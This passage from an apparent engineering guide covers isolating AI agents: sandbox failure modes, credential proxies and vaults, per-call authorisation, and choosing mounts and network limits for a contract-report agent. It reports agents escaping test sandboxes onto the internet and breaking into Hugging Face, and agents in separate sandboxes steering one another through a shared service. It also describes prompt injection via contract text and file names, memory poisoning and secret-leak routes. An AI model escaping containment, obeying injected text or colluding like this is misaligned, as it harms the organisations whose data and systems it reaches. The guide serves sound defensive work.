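The sandbox became generally available in GitLab 18.8. In version 19.6, GitLab added a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail instead of running without the sandbox. The owner of a top-level group can switch it on for every project in the group, and individual projects can't switch it off. The setting only checks for a command named `srt`, and a project that uses its own container image or setup script controls which program has that name. GitLab therefore warns that the setting can't guarantee isolation for those projects. It suggests further limiting such jobs with a firewall on the runner's host, which would work whether or not the sandbox started.

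Other systems also leave this choice to the operator. Claude Almanac, an unofficial copy of Claude Code's documentation, describes a setting for organisations that require sandboxing, `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`, which turns a missing sandbox into a hard failure. Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, can enforce the choice earlier. In an example from its agent-sandbox project, a policy blocks the creation of any sandbox whose definition doesn't name a runtime class, the setting that selects the isolation technology.

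When a sandbox fails closed, any fault in it stops the agent's work. In June 2026, a change to GitLab's default agent configuration stopped some flows from starting when sandboxing was on. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) attributes the failure to the sandbox's proxy, which couldn't handle a type of connection that the flows needed. GitLab reversed the change. During such an outage, a team with a deadline has a strong reason to switch the sandbox off.

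A late report on supplier contracts does less harm than leaked prices, so the contract agent should fail closed. Before copying in any contracts, the harness can also have the sandbox try to contact an address that should be off limits, and end the run if the connection succeeds. This tests whether the network limit works, which is more useful than knowing that a program with the right name is installed.

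### Fewer approval prompts

A sandbox that fails open is especially dangerous if the harness relies on it and has stopped asking people for approval. Reducing these requests is a large part of the appeal of sandboxing. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports an 84% fall in permission prompts for Claude Code, based on "our internal usage". It doesn't give the number of users, length of time or mix of tasks, so the figure is a company's observation of its own staff and not a controlled comparison.

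Prompts fall by 84% because Claude Code doesn't need approval for commands that stay within the sandbox's limits. The percentage therefore measures how much of the work fits inside those limits, but doesn't directly measure how much harm they prevent. The drop would probably be large for a programmer who edits and tests local files, and smaller for the contract agent if each query to the payment service still needed approval. A developer could also reduce prompts by loosening the sandbox, which would make the agent less safe.

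Showing users fewer permission prompts could improve the decisions they still make, since users pay less attention when they see many. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, most of them probably for safe, routine commands.

### Whether a sandbox is enough for a capable agent

By late May 2026, agents in OpenAI's training and testing systems had found a way onto the open internet. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has since redesigned the network around its agents. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had reached real organisations during tests. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) assesses the debate that followed over whether better sandboxes would have been enough to contain the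 agents.

Coder's chief executive blames poorly built sandboxes. He argues in TechRadar that many lack ordinary network controls and separated privileges, and that the OpenAI incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. The chief technology officer of Advania UK, an IT services company, takes a similar view of the summer's incidents in TechRadar's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*. He traces three out of four to the same kind of mistake by one outside evaluator, Irregular. The SandboxEscapeBench results also fit this view, since every escape relied on a known error or flaw.

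Others doubt that any single boundary will hold. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes seven independent layers of control for the company's own experiments, each designed on the assumption that others may fail. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) of Anthropic write in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that sandboxes are sometimes insecure "in ways that are hard to anticipate". Capable models have defeated strong isolation in tests, and Schneier (2026) argues in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain one.

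Containment can also fail when each sandbox's boundary holds. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green describes how agents in separate sandboxes changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions in a service they shared. A stronger boundary around each sandbox wouldn't have stopped this, because the agents were using a connection that the design allowed.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating different failures as one. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* separates Anthropic's case, in which a misconfigured test environment exposed real systems, from OpenAI's, in which the model reportedly exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. Careful configuration would probably have prevented the Anthropic failure. It can't remove an unknown flaw, but it can limit what an attacker gains by exploiting one. Coder's chief executive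 may be right that better configuration would have changed the outcome at OpenAI, but he couldn't show it. When he tried to grade OpenAI's environment with the taxonomy, the public accounts lacked most of the information he needed.

Many of the participants in this argument have something to sell. Coder provides the environments in which companies run development tools and agents, so it benefits if customers think that good configuration solves the problem. CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits if customers want more layers. Vecta Compute's *Why Sandboxing Is Not Enough for Agent Isolation* (2026) argues that containers and virtual machines aren't sufficient, and the company promotes security enforced by infrastructure instead. NVIDIA sells infrastructure and gives infrastructure the final authority over what an agent can do, though it concedes that this enforcement "is not infallible".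 Advania's technology officer observes that a misconfigured sandbox is also a convenient explanation for AI companies, because they can patch it and declare the incident closed.

The two sides differ less in their practical advice than in their arguments. Coder's chief executive also recommends combining several controls, and CrowdStrike's layers include ordinary isolation. For the contract agent, this means using a microVM while planning for the possibility that it fails. The developer should run the microVM on a host that does no other work for the company. An attacker who broke out could still copy the supplier contracts, a serious loss, but wouldn't find the payment service's key or the session log on that machine.

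## Giving an agent authority without giving it secrets

The contract agent's developer doesn't want the payment key on the sandbox's machine, but the payment service accepts only requests that carry the key. Developers usually give the program the key anyway. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls this "authorization by exposure" because it equates permission to act with possession of a secret.

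An agent can have an operation carried out without holding the secret it requires, just as a hotel guest can have the receptionist fetch her suitcase from a locked room without holding the key. Yu and colleagues want an agent to be able to cause an operation that its user has authorised without gaining "reusable authority", meaning the ability to cause more than one operation. An attacker can defeat this aim by extracting the secret or by getting the agent to misuse it, and a control that prevents extraction may do nothing to prevent misuse.

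### A token in the sandbox's environment

Programs often receive secrets as environment variables, which are named values that a program gets when it starts and normally passes on to every program it starts. Suppose the developer puts the payment key in a variable called `PAYMENTS_KEY` when she sets up the sandbox. The shell has the key, so the script that the shell starts has it too, and so does the package that the script loads to extract tables. A malicious package can read it with one line of code. Moving the key to a file doesn't help if all this code runs under the same user account.

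The key is usually a bearer token, so the service accepts it from anyone who presents it. A stolen copy works from any computer until it expires or someone revokes it. A prompt injection that misleads the model for a few seconds can therefore give an attacker access to the account for months.

A key can also leak without an attacker. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) lists printed output, process arguments and configuration output among the places where this happens. If the contract agent's script crashes and prints its settings, including the key, the harness adds the output to the message list, and the key ends up in the model's context and the session log. Yu and colleagues cite an audit of 17,022 agent skills (packaged instructions and scripts) that found exploitable, persistent leaks in 520 of them.

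OpenAI tells developers to keep credentials out of prompts, agent instructions, task files and generated artefacts. It also tells them to keep credentials out of any committed manifest, the file that declares what a fresh workspace contains, because developers share it along with their code. If the sandbox needs a secret at start-up, the manifest can set it as an environment variable, and the developer can mark the entry as ephemeral so that the software rebuilds it each time instead of saving it. OpenAI also advises limiting each storage key to the mount that needs it, leaving secrets and local tokens out of saved files, and reviewing artefacts before they leave the sandbox. These rules reduce the number of copies of a secret, but code running in the sandbox can still read it, even from an ephemeral variable.

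### Anthropic's two patterns

After moving the harness out of the container, Anthropic used two arrangements to keep tokens away from the code that Claude writes.

In one of them, the set-up process ties the token to a resource. For a code repository, it works like this:

1. While the sandbox is starting, the set-up process uses the repository's access token to copy the repository into it.
2. It also configures the copy's "remote", the address with which Git exchanges changes.
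3. Claude later runs `git push` or `git pull` as usual, without supplying a token.

A developer who copies this pattern has to check where the token is stored. In ordinary Git use, people often put the token in the remote's address, which Git stores in a plain-text file that any script in the workspace can open. Anthropic says its tokens are never reachable from the sandbox. *Managed Agents*, a third-party mirror of documentation for the service, lists Git operations among the requests to which a proxy adds credentials after they leave the sandbox, which would keep the token out of that file.

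The other arrangement uses a vault, which is a store of credentials outside the sandbox, and a credential proxy, which adds a credential to an authorised request. For a tool connected through MCP, the steps are:

1. The developer stores the user's access token in the vault.
2. Claude asks for a tool call, such as a search in the company's ticketing system.
3. The call goes to the proxy, along with a token that identifies only the session.
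4. The proxy uses the session token to find the right credential in the vault.
5. The proxy calls the outside service with that credential and returns the result.

Since the harness never receives the credential, an attacker who took over the harness could make calls through the proxy but couldn't steal the credential and use it elsewhere.

### Placeholders for command-line programs

Many command-line programs don't use MCP and instead read a key from an environment variable. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes putting a meaningless placeholder in that variable in the sandbox and having a proxy replace it with the real secret as the request leaves. A script that prints the variable gets only the placeholder. OpenAI offers the same feature for the sandboxes it hosts.

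The protection depends on which hosts the proxy will send the real secret to. OpenAI keeps one list of hosts that the sandbox may contact and another of hosts to which the proxy may send the secret. Anthropic also lets developers limit the hosts for each secret, and strongly recommends doing so. Without that limit, if the network rules allowed the connection, a script could send the placeholder to an attacker's server and the proxy would replace it with the real secret.

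By default, Anthropic's proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key in both the request's headers, where most services expect a key, and its body, which carries the content. A misled agent could write the placeholder into a page on an approved note-taking service. The proxy would then put the real key on the page, and the agent could read it back. Restricting replacement to the headers prevents this.

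Placeholders also fail with some programs. Some cloud services require the client to compute a signature from its key, and a signature computed from a placeholder is wrong. Other programs exchange their key for a temporary session token, and in Anthropic's system that token comes back into the sandbox in full. Both companies suggest doing such work outside the sandbox.

HTTPS encrypts a request before it reaches the proxy. According to Anthropic's guide to secure deployment, a developer who runs her own proxy must therefore have it decrypt the traffic, and the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs ignore the usual proxy settings, so she also has to redirect their traffic at the network level. Alternatively, she can avoid the decryption by using a custom tool outside the sandbox that makes the authenticated request itself.

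### An experiment with one vendor's vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (September 2026), Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested whether such a vault prevents its secrets from leaking. All five authors work for Corvic AI, and they tested the company's own product, Corvic Security Vault, in the company's own account on the platform.

In Corvic's system, the agent's code names a connector, such as "GitHub", and the platform adds the credential to requests for that connector's address. The researchers ran two experiments from inside the sandbox, one with a GitHub connector and one with a connector for FRED, an economic data service. They wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand. Some probes searched environment variables and twelve common credential files for the secret. Others sent requests to "echo" services, which return whatever they receive,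 to see whether the platform attached the credential to traffic for the wrong address. The researchers also tried to reach the cloud provider's metadata service, where a program can often fetch credentials for the machine it runs on.

All 16 probes gave the expected result. GitHub accepted the agent's request as authenticated, although the code supplied no credential. The searches found no secret, the echo services returned none, and the metadata requests timed out.

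FRED expects the key in the web address, but Corvic's configuration put it in a header, so FRED rejected the connector's request. The researchers scored this separately as a fault in function, not in security, but it weakens the FRED experiment. FRED's error message proves that the sandbox had a network connection, but because no request succeeded, there is no proof that the platform was adding the key at all. If it wasn't, the key's absence from the echo services means little. The GitHub experiment doesn't have this problem.

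Kenney and colleagues call the study small and purposive, and they don't estimate a failure rate. They didn't repeat trials, test redirects or have anyone attack the system, and they didn't verify the vault's encryption or its separation between customers. The results are good evidence that the basic mechanism worked on one day in one configuration. An independent team would have to attack the product to show much more.

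### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler recorded statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the company's billing records.

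The compiler's code for writing the output was correct. Hardy traced the failure to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and the system's permission, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular write. Checking file names didn't solve the problem because nobody could keep the compiler's list of sensitive files complete. He proposed capabilities instead. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file, but can't give it one for the billing file without already having one.

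A credential proxy is in the same position as the compiler, because it acts on the agent's request using authority from the vault. Suppose the payment key also permits changes to suppliers' bank details, and a hidden line in a contract causes the model to request a change to an account number. The proxy receives a well-formed request for an approved address, adds the key and forwards it. The supplier's next payment then goes to the attacker, even though the key never leaked.

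Kenney and colleagues make the same point about their own product. They scored threats by likelihood and impact, out of 25, before and after adding the vault. By their judgement, the vault cuts the danger from a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the danger from a connector with too many privileges only from 20 to 15, because it doesn't change what a valid token can do.

### Narrow scope and short life

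A read-only payment key would have stopped the change of bank details, no matter how badly the attacker had misled the model. So it is surprising at first that Anthropic objects to narrower tokens on the grounds that they rely on guesses about what Claude can't do.

The objection is right about indirect effects. A service can reliably refuse a write from a read-only key, but the developer still has to foresee everything someone could accomplish by reading. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth, the common standard for granting a program access to an account, settles permissions when it issues the token. It doesn't restrict how the program then combines permitted operations. The contract agent needs permission to read prices and to write the report, and those two permissions are enough to leak one supplier's prices to another.

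Even if limiting a token's permissions is no substitute for keeping it out of the sandbox, there is still reason to limit the permissions of a token held behind a proxy. Anthropic's deployment guide recommends both a proxy and minimal permissions for the agent's account. Using both reduces the damage if a developer misjudges what the model can do.

Giving a token a short lifetime limits how long it is useful if stolen. It does little to prevent misuse during the run, since a misled agent can send a harmful request within seconds of receiving a fresh token. Automatic renewal weakens the protection further. Anthropic's and OpenAI's vaults can both refresh an expired OAuth token on the user's behalf, so the agent keeps its access until someone withdraws the underlying grant, even though each access token may last only an hour.

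In Anthropic's system, replacing or deleting a credential takes effect in running sessions without a restart. With OpenAI's environment credentials, a replacement applies only to new sessions, and deleting a stored credential doesn't revoke the original token or stop running sessions. After a suspected leak, the developer has to revoke the token at the service that issued it.

### Authorising single actions

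The developer can also have a program check each request before it runs. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes deciding which tools an agent has from deciding whether a particular call, with its particular values, is acceptable. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three agent toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. By default, all three limited the available tools, but none checked whether the values in a call were authorised, so an agent allowed to issue refunds could send one to any account the model named.

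Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is an ordinary program with no model in it. It refuses a call unless the tool is on a list, the account or customer is on a list of approved values, and any amount is a finite number below a ceiling. If repeating an action would do harm, it also requires a unique label that stops the action from running twice. If an error occurs, it refuses the call. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default code carried out a change to an attacker's account, and ScopeGate refused the same call.

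ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. Over 40 further rounds, a model acting as the attacker received the reason for each refusal, and all 29 of its unauthorised attempts still failed. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate check. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the gate and the tests, and he presents the lack of successful bypasses as a result for this test suite only. An earlier version mistakenly accepted "not a number" as an amount of money.

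*AgentCap* (2026) puts similar limits into a signed token. The token names one agent, action, resource and session, and sets an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. A gateway checks these before each action. If the agent passes the task to another agent, the new token must cover the same action and resource, and it cannot allow more calls or expire later than the original. Each handover also reduces the number of further handovers allowed, so the chain has to end.

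Both designs require a person to list the acceptable values in advance. A model must not write this list, because an injected instruction could then change it. This approach works well for account numbers but badly for tasks like "write a fair summary of the supplier's terms". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that the hard problem is turning a task described in ordinary language into something a program can enforce, and that the token's format matters less.

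### Human approval

A person can judge cases that no list covers. In Yu and colleagues' protocol, the agent proposes one exact operation, and the user reviews and signs it on her own device. The signature covers that operation and a fresh random value, so an attacker can't reuse it for anything else. A separate program called the custodian checks the signature, unlocks the secret, performs the operation and returns only the result. Yu and colleagues judged from public documentation that existing credential proxies keep the secret safe but don't tie an approval to a specific operation, though they were comparing those proxies with their own design.

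The protocol adds less than a millisecond of computing time to each call. The main burden is on the person's attention, as with Claude Code's permission prompts. A signature proves that the manager approved a particular change of bank details, but not that she checked the account number against the supplier's letter. Approval therefore works best for rare actions with serious consequences.

### One credential for many runs

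All these limits weaken when several agents share a credential. Suppose the company uses one payment-service account for the contract agent, an agent that corrects invoices and another that forecasts spending. The account must have every permission any of them needs, so the contract agent can now change invoices. The shared token has to last as long as the longest job. Revoking it stops all three agents, which gives staff a reason to delay when they suspect a leak.

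Sharing secrets also makes it harder to establish who did what. The payment service's log has the same account name beside every query, so an investigator can't tell from it which run looked up a supplier's prices. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that sharing secrets in multi-agent systems makes least privilege and traceability hard to maintain.

Anthropic's vaults group credentials by end user, and the developer chooses which vaults to attach to each session, so different people's sessions don't have to share a token. However, when a session contains several agents, the vault's credentials apply to all of them. A proxy can record which session each request came from, but only for requests that pass through it.

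### How the contract agent queries the payment service

The developer gives the sandbox no key, no placeholder and no network route to the payment service. She adds a tool on the company's server that accepts a list of suppliers and a year, and returns the total paid to each. Before the run starts, her set-up program takes the permitted suppliers from the company's contract register rather than from the contracts themselves, because a supplier could have planted text in a contract.

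When the model calls the tool, the harness passes on the call with the run's identity. The tool refuses the call if a supplier isn't on the list, the year is out of range or the run has reached its query limit. Otherwise, it obtains a read-only token for this run that expires after fifteen minutes, makes the query, and logs the run, the suppliers and the time. It never returns bank details. If the company used Anthropic's hosted harness instead, it could keep the same tool inside its private network and connect it through an MCP tunnel. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes these tunnels as a way to reach internal services without exposing them to the internet.

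The manager approves the finished report. She doesn't approve individual queries because they only read totals and she would soon stop looking at them. The run has no valid token during the two days she takes to approve the report. If the agent needs another figure afterwards, the tool has to request a new token, and the company's identity system can reject the request if the agent has lost its access in the meantime.

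The script that builds the report needs the totals, so the harness writes them to a file in the workspace. A malicious package could read that file, and a misled model could still put one supplier's total into another supplier's report. The manager has to catch a misplaced total when she reviews the preview, and a short check outside the sandbox can help by flagging any total that belongs to another supplier.

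## Choosing which files and storage to mount

The model, the scripts it writes and the third-party package can all read the files in the contract agent's workspace, so the developer limits leaks and accidents largely by choosing what to put there. To supply a document from the company's store, she can paste its text into the prompt, copy the file into the workspace, or mount the storage so that it appears in the workspace as a directory.

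### Pasting, copying and mounting

| Method | What the agent can read | What it can change | Risk of damage to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting | The pasted text | Nothing in the store | None |
| Copying | The version current at the time of copying | The copy, unless file permissions prevent it | None, unless a program later writes the copy back |
| Read-only mount | The folder's current contents, including later changes | Nothing in the folder | None from the agent |
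| Writable mount | The folder's current contents, including later changes | Every file in the folder | The agent can overwrite or delete it |

All of these methods let the agent read the document, so a misled agent can leak a price from a read-only mount as easily as from a pasted paragraph.

Pasting a document into the context works well if it is short. The model receives all of the text, including any hidden instructions, and the text uses up context. If the documents are mounted as files instead, a script can extract the prices from four hundred contracts, and the model receives only the resulting table. OpenAI advises developers to mount large documents rather than paste them.

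Copying files into the sandbox gives the agent a fixed version of them. OpenAI's Agents API, in which OpenAI runs the harness, does this for the sandboxes it hosts. According to OpenAI's *Files and artifacts*, a request to create a session can include at most 50 files, so the developer would have to pack the contracts into an archive or add more files after the sandbox connects. The service refuses an upload if a file already exists at the destination, so a new input can't silently replace an old one.

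Mounting storage lets the agent see amended contracts immediately, without copying files. But if a contract changes during a run, the agent's report may mix old and new terms, and it becomes harder to reproduce what the agent read.

### OpenAI's Manifest

OpenAI added the Manifest to its Agents SDK in April 2026. It declares what a fresh workspace contains, and its entries can be:

- new files and directories, such as a task description or an empty output folder
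- files and directories copied from the host machine
- Git repositories, which the software fetches into the workspace
- mounts of outside storage, such as Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage or Azure Blob Storage

The manifest can also create user accounts and groups inside the sandbox.

Each entry's path is relative to the workspace. It can't be absolute, like `/etc`, or use `..`, the notation for a parent directory, to leave the workspace. An entry can therefore create `contracts/harlow.pdf` but not `../personnel/`. OpenAI says this rule is meant to keep manifests portable, so the same manifest should work on a laptop and in a hosted sandbox.

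There are two exceptions to look for when reviewing a manifest. OpenAI's *Sandbox clients* explains that a mount's own path setting accepts an absolute path and uses it unchanged. OpenAI's *Concepts* describes `extraPathGrants`, a setting that gives access to named directories outside the workspace. OpenAI recommends granting as little as possible and making shared inputs read-only.

The path rule applies to the manifest but doesn't restrict the agent's shell. In OpenAI's launch example, the developer copies a folder of financial figures into the workspace and tells the agent to answer "using only files in data/". The example runs in a local workspace on the developer's machine, so "only" is an instruction to the model. The strength of the sandbox's isolation determines what else the agent's commands can read.

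Users and groups let the developer set different rights for different directories. For example, she can create an account called `analyst` that can read one directory and write to another, then run the model's tools under it. OpenAI says these settings become ordinary Unix file permissions. Under those permissions, an agent with write access to a directory can delete a read-only contract in it and put another file in its place. Most of these permissions do not restrict an administrator account.

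Sandboxes differ in the kinds of storage they can mount. OpenAI lists six for Docker containers, three for the provider Modal and none for Vercel. Whether commands can run under a chosen account also depends on the host or the container. OpenAI says that software unable to enforce part of a manifest should fail early instead of ignoring that part. The developer can test enforcement by having the sandbox attempt a forbidden write before the run starts.

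A snapshot saves a workspace's contents so that a new sandbox can start from them, but it leaves out mounted remote storage. Confidential contracts kept in mounted storage therefore don't accumulate in old snapshots. However, if a script extracts contract text into an ordinary workspace directory, the snapshot includes that text.

### Choosing mounts for the contract report

Suppose the company's document store looks like this:

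```
document-store/              48,200 files
  personnel/                  6,100
  finance/                   11,700
  sales/                     21,300
  procurement/                9,100
    tenders/                  4,800
    correspondence/           3,050
    templates/                   40
    contracts/                1,210
      expired/                  690
      drafts/                   120
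      active/                   400
```

The easiest choice is to mount the whole store and tell the agent where to look. The developer instead works through five steps.

1. **List the inputs.** The report needs the active supplier contracts, one report template and the list of permitted suppliers from the contract register.
2. **Narrow each input to a folder or file.** She mounts `procurement/contracts/active/` and copies in the one template. In object storage such as S3, a folder is only a shared beginning of file names, called a prefix. The final slash matters, because an access rule for names that begin with `procurement/contracts/active` would also match a later folder called `active-disputes`.
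3. **Make the inputs read-only.** She sets this on the mount and also gives the storage account permission only to read. The host attaches the storage, so the key stays out of the sandbox.
4. **Give outputs their own directory.** The agent can write to `output/` and to a scratch directory, but nowhere else in the workspace.
5. **Inspect outputs before they leave.** A program on the company's server collects the report and checks it before anyone opens it.

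The resulting workspace is much smaller than the store:

```
workspace/
  contracts/      400 files   read-only mount
  reference/        2 files   read-only copies
  working/          empty     writable
  output/           empty     writable
```

The agent can read 401 of the store's 48,200 files, less than 1%. The supplier list is the other file in `reference/`, and the harness later adds the payment totals there.

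Setting permissions for each directory allows finer control than a single setting for the whole workspace. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in profiles for Codex, its coding agent: one that allows only reading, one that also allows writes in the workspace and temporary directories, and one without local restrictions. The second profile suits a programmer whose agent edits code, but it would let the contract agent alter any contracts copied into the workspace.

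The inspection program accepts one file with an expected name, type and size. It refuses symbolic links, files that redirect to another path, because a harness that doesn't check for them could follow one and copy a private file from its own server into the report. It also removes scripts and external images from the web page. When a browser fetches an external image, it sends the image's address to an outside server, and a misled agent could have put a price in that address.

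The manager also needs to know that the report she approved is the one that goes out. In OpenAI-hosted sandboxes, files under `/workspace/outputs` become immutable artefacts when a turn ends. A later edit produces a new version, so an approval can refer to one fixed file. The developer gets the same effect by storing the inspected report on the company's server, where the agent can't change it, and showing the manager that copy.

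### Judging sources in combination

Besides checking whether the task needs each folder, the developer has to consider what an attacker could do with all the sources together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. The attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it by collecting the private data and sending it out. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this attack.

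A single folder can meet more than one condition. The active contracts contain confidential prices, and suppliers wrote much of the text. Bowley's *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* lists supplier documents as untrusted inputs. Once the folder is mounted, the contract agent therefore meets two conditions, and the developer has to remove the third.

Data may still leave a sandbox that has no network connection, because the agent can write it to a mounted folder that other people can read. If a company shares a folder with its suppliers and the agent can write there, the suppliers can read any file it saves. For every mount, the developer should find out who wrote the files, who would be harmed if they leaked, and who can read what the agent adds.

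Willison distrusts products marketed as detecting injected instructions. Their sellers often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. He notes that vendors usually fixed reported vulnerabilities in their own products by blocking the route by which data left. Users who combine tools from several sources have no vendor to block that route for them.

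Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable check. Property C is wider than Willison's third condition because it also covers actions that send no data out, such as deleting a file.

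The developer could apply the rule to the contract agent in three ways. She could drop A by admitting only text from trusted authors, as Meta suggests for an internal coding agent, but suppliers wrote the contracts. She could drop B by using invented contracts, which is useful for testing but can't produce the real report. That leaves restricting C by closing the network, limiting writes to the agent's own directories and having the manager approve the result.

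Installing the package requires an outside connection, which seems to conflict with this. Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session if the change goes only one way. The agent can use the internet first, then lose that connection before it gets access to internal systems. The contract developer can install the package while the sandbox has no access to the contracts, then disconnect the network and mount them. OpenAI's Agents SDK can't add a mount to a running sandbox, so she would save the installed package in an image and start a second sandbox from that image. A malicious package could still tamper with the report, but it would have no connection for sending out the prices.

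### Objections and later answers

Meta's rule allows an agent to combine A and C, which means it can read untrusted text and change things. Willison disagreed in *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025), because such an agent may do harm even without access to private data. For example, if an agent reads suppliers' web pages and maintains a folder of public payment instructions, a line injected into one of those pages could make it replace a bank account number.

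Meta has a partial answer, since property B covers sensitive systems as well as private data, and a folder of payment instructions could count as a sensitive system. Meta also says that the rule addresses only the most serious consequences of prompt injection and doesn't replace least privilege. But to apply property B this way, the developer has to recognise in advance which ordinary folders are sensitive. Willison's objection is therefore still a valid warning against treating any pair as safe, though he conceded that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

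Human approval, Meta's fallback for an agent with all three properties, can fail to protect data even when the reviewer is attentive. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that approving an outgoing message doesn't undo the fact that the agent has already read sensitive records, and the data may still leave by another permitted path. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting both what the agent reads and what it sends, and testing capabilities both individually and in combination.

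Bowley thinks the rule's three conditions restrict more uses of agents than people realize. Meta concedes that some highly sought-after uses will be hard to fit within the rule, such as background processes that nobody is watching.

Meta presents the rule as necessary only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) welcomed Meta's statement that the problem was unsolved, and complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said it could be fixed. Anthropic has since become much more confident about Claude Code's defences. If independent tests show that this confidence is justified, the case for keeping untrusted text away from private data will weaken. The limits on files and outgoing data will remain necessary, because a malicious package can read a contract and send it out without prompt injection.

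### A read-only source that contains instructions

A read-only mount stops the agent from changing or deleting the contracts, but it doesn't protect the agent from malicious instructions in them. If Harlow, one of the suppliers, hides an instruction in its PDF, the model can read it as easily as it could from a writable mount.

File names can also contain instructions. When OpenAI's Agents SDK prepares a run, it adds a listing of the workspace's files to the model's instructions. If that listing includes a name chosen by a supplier, the supplier's text reaches the model before the agent opens any file. The developer can give copied files neutral names, such as contract numbers, but files in a read-only mount keep the names they have in the store.

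One remedy is to split the work by supplier. If the four hundred contracts came from 130 suppliers, the harness could start 130 short runs, each with one supplier's contracts. Each run would return a few fixed fields, such as a price and a renewal date, and a program would check that the price is a number and the date is valid. A second agent would write the report from those fields. Harlow's hidden instruction could then falsify Harlow's own figures, but it couldn't reach another supplier's prices. The protection depends on narrow fields, because a free-text summary could carry the instruction into the second agent's context.

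The contract agent's report compares the wording of clauses across suppliers, and fixed fields can't capture that wording. Its developer therefore keeps all the contracts in one workspace and accepts that an injected instruction may distort the report. The closed network and the inspection limit where the prices can be sent, but the manager has to judge whether the report is fair.

### A writable mount shared by several runs

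Suppose three runs of the contract agent, for three departments, all write to one mounted folder that contains `index.csv`, a list of finished reports. If two runs read the list at the same moment and each adds a row and saves the file, the later save erases the earlier row. Locking the file while one run edits it prevents this, but two runs can still record incompatible conclusions in different files. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists consistent shared state across several agents as an open problem.

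A shared folder also lets an attack outlast the run where it began. An instruction in Harlow's contract might lead an agent to save a note that Harlow's prices need no checking. In the next run, the agent finds the note in a company folder and has little reason to doubt it. OpenAI calls this context and memory poisoning, and tells developers to isolate and review any context that persists between tasks. Developers should treat the notes agents keep for later runs the same way, even if they look like private scratch paper, because they affect what those runs do.

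The departments may also have different access rights. If one run can read the personnel files and saves an extract in the shared folder, the other two can read the extract without permission to see the originals. Google's guidance, which Willison quotes, is that agents acting for groups should have distinct identities and clear authorisation rules, partly to prevent such access across users.

Restoring a snapshot returns the agent's workspace to its earlier state, but a bad note in a mounted shared folder stays there because the snapshot doesn't include that folder. The storage service can keep old versions of each file so that staff can recover an overwritten one, but someone has to notice the damage first.

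It is safer to give each run a separate output directory that no other run can write to. A program outside the sandboxes then checks the finished files and adds the accepted ones to a common folder, which later runs can mount read-only. Only this program edits `index.csv`, so the runs can't erase each other's rows. Files aren't shared until the check is complete, which is fine for reports but awkward for agents that have to work on the same file at once.

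### A task whose files nobody can list in advance

Some contracts refer to amendments that the company filed as letters. The developer can't list these letters before the run, because finding the references is part of the agent's job. Suppose 85 of the 3,050 files in `correspondence/` turn out to be these letters. Mounting the whole folder would also expose the other 2,965 files, which include complaints and negotiations with competing suppliers.

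She could put a search tool on the company's server instead. The agent gives it a contract number, and the tool finds the letters filed under that number and copies them into the workspace. It returns no other file names, since a name like `harlow-termination-draft` would itself disclose information. The tool accepts only numbers from the list of active contracts and stops after a set number of letters, so a planted reference can't make the agent retrieve the whole archive. Copies work well here because the harness can add them during the run and later changes to the archive won't affect them.

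The tool's rule will miss some letters, such as one filed under the wrong number. When a legitimate task outgrows its scope, OpenAI recommends pausing it and asking for a decision, and prefers time-limited permission to expanding access permanently. The agent can describe the missing letter, and an employee who knows the archive can look for it and decide whether to add it. She should first check what is already in the workspace, because a letter that is harmless alongside one supplier's contracts may reveal a negotiating position alongside another's.

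Sometimes an agent needs to search everything, for example to find every document that mentions a recalled part. The developer can then give it broad read access in a sandbox with no network connection and no writable mount, and have it return only a list of document numbers for a person to review.

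## Choosing which network destinations and ports to open

An agent that can read widely does less harm if the data can't leave the sandbox. Data can leave through egress, which is traffic that starts inside the sandbox, such as a script's request for a package. It can also leave through an exposed port, where someone outside starts the connection and a program in the sandbox answers. That answer can carry data out even if the developer has blocked all egress.

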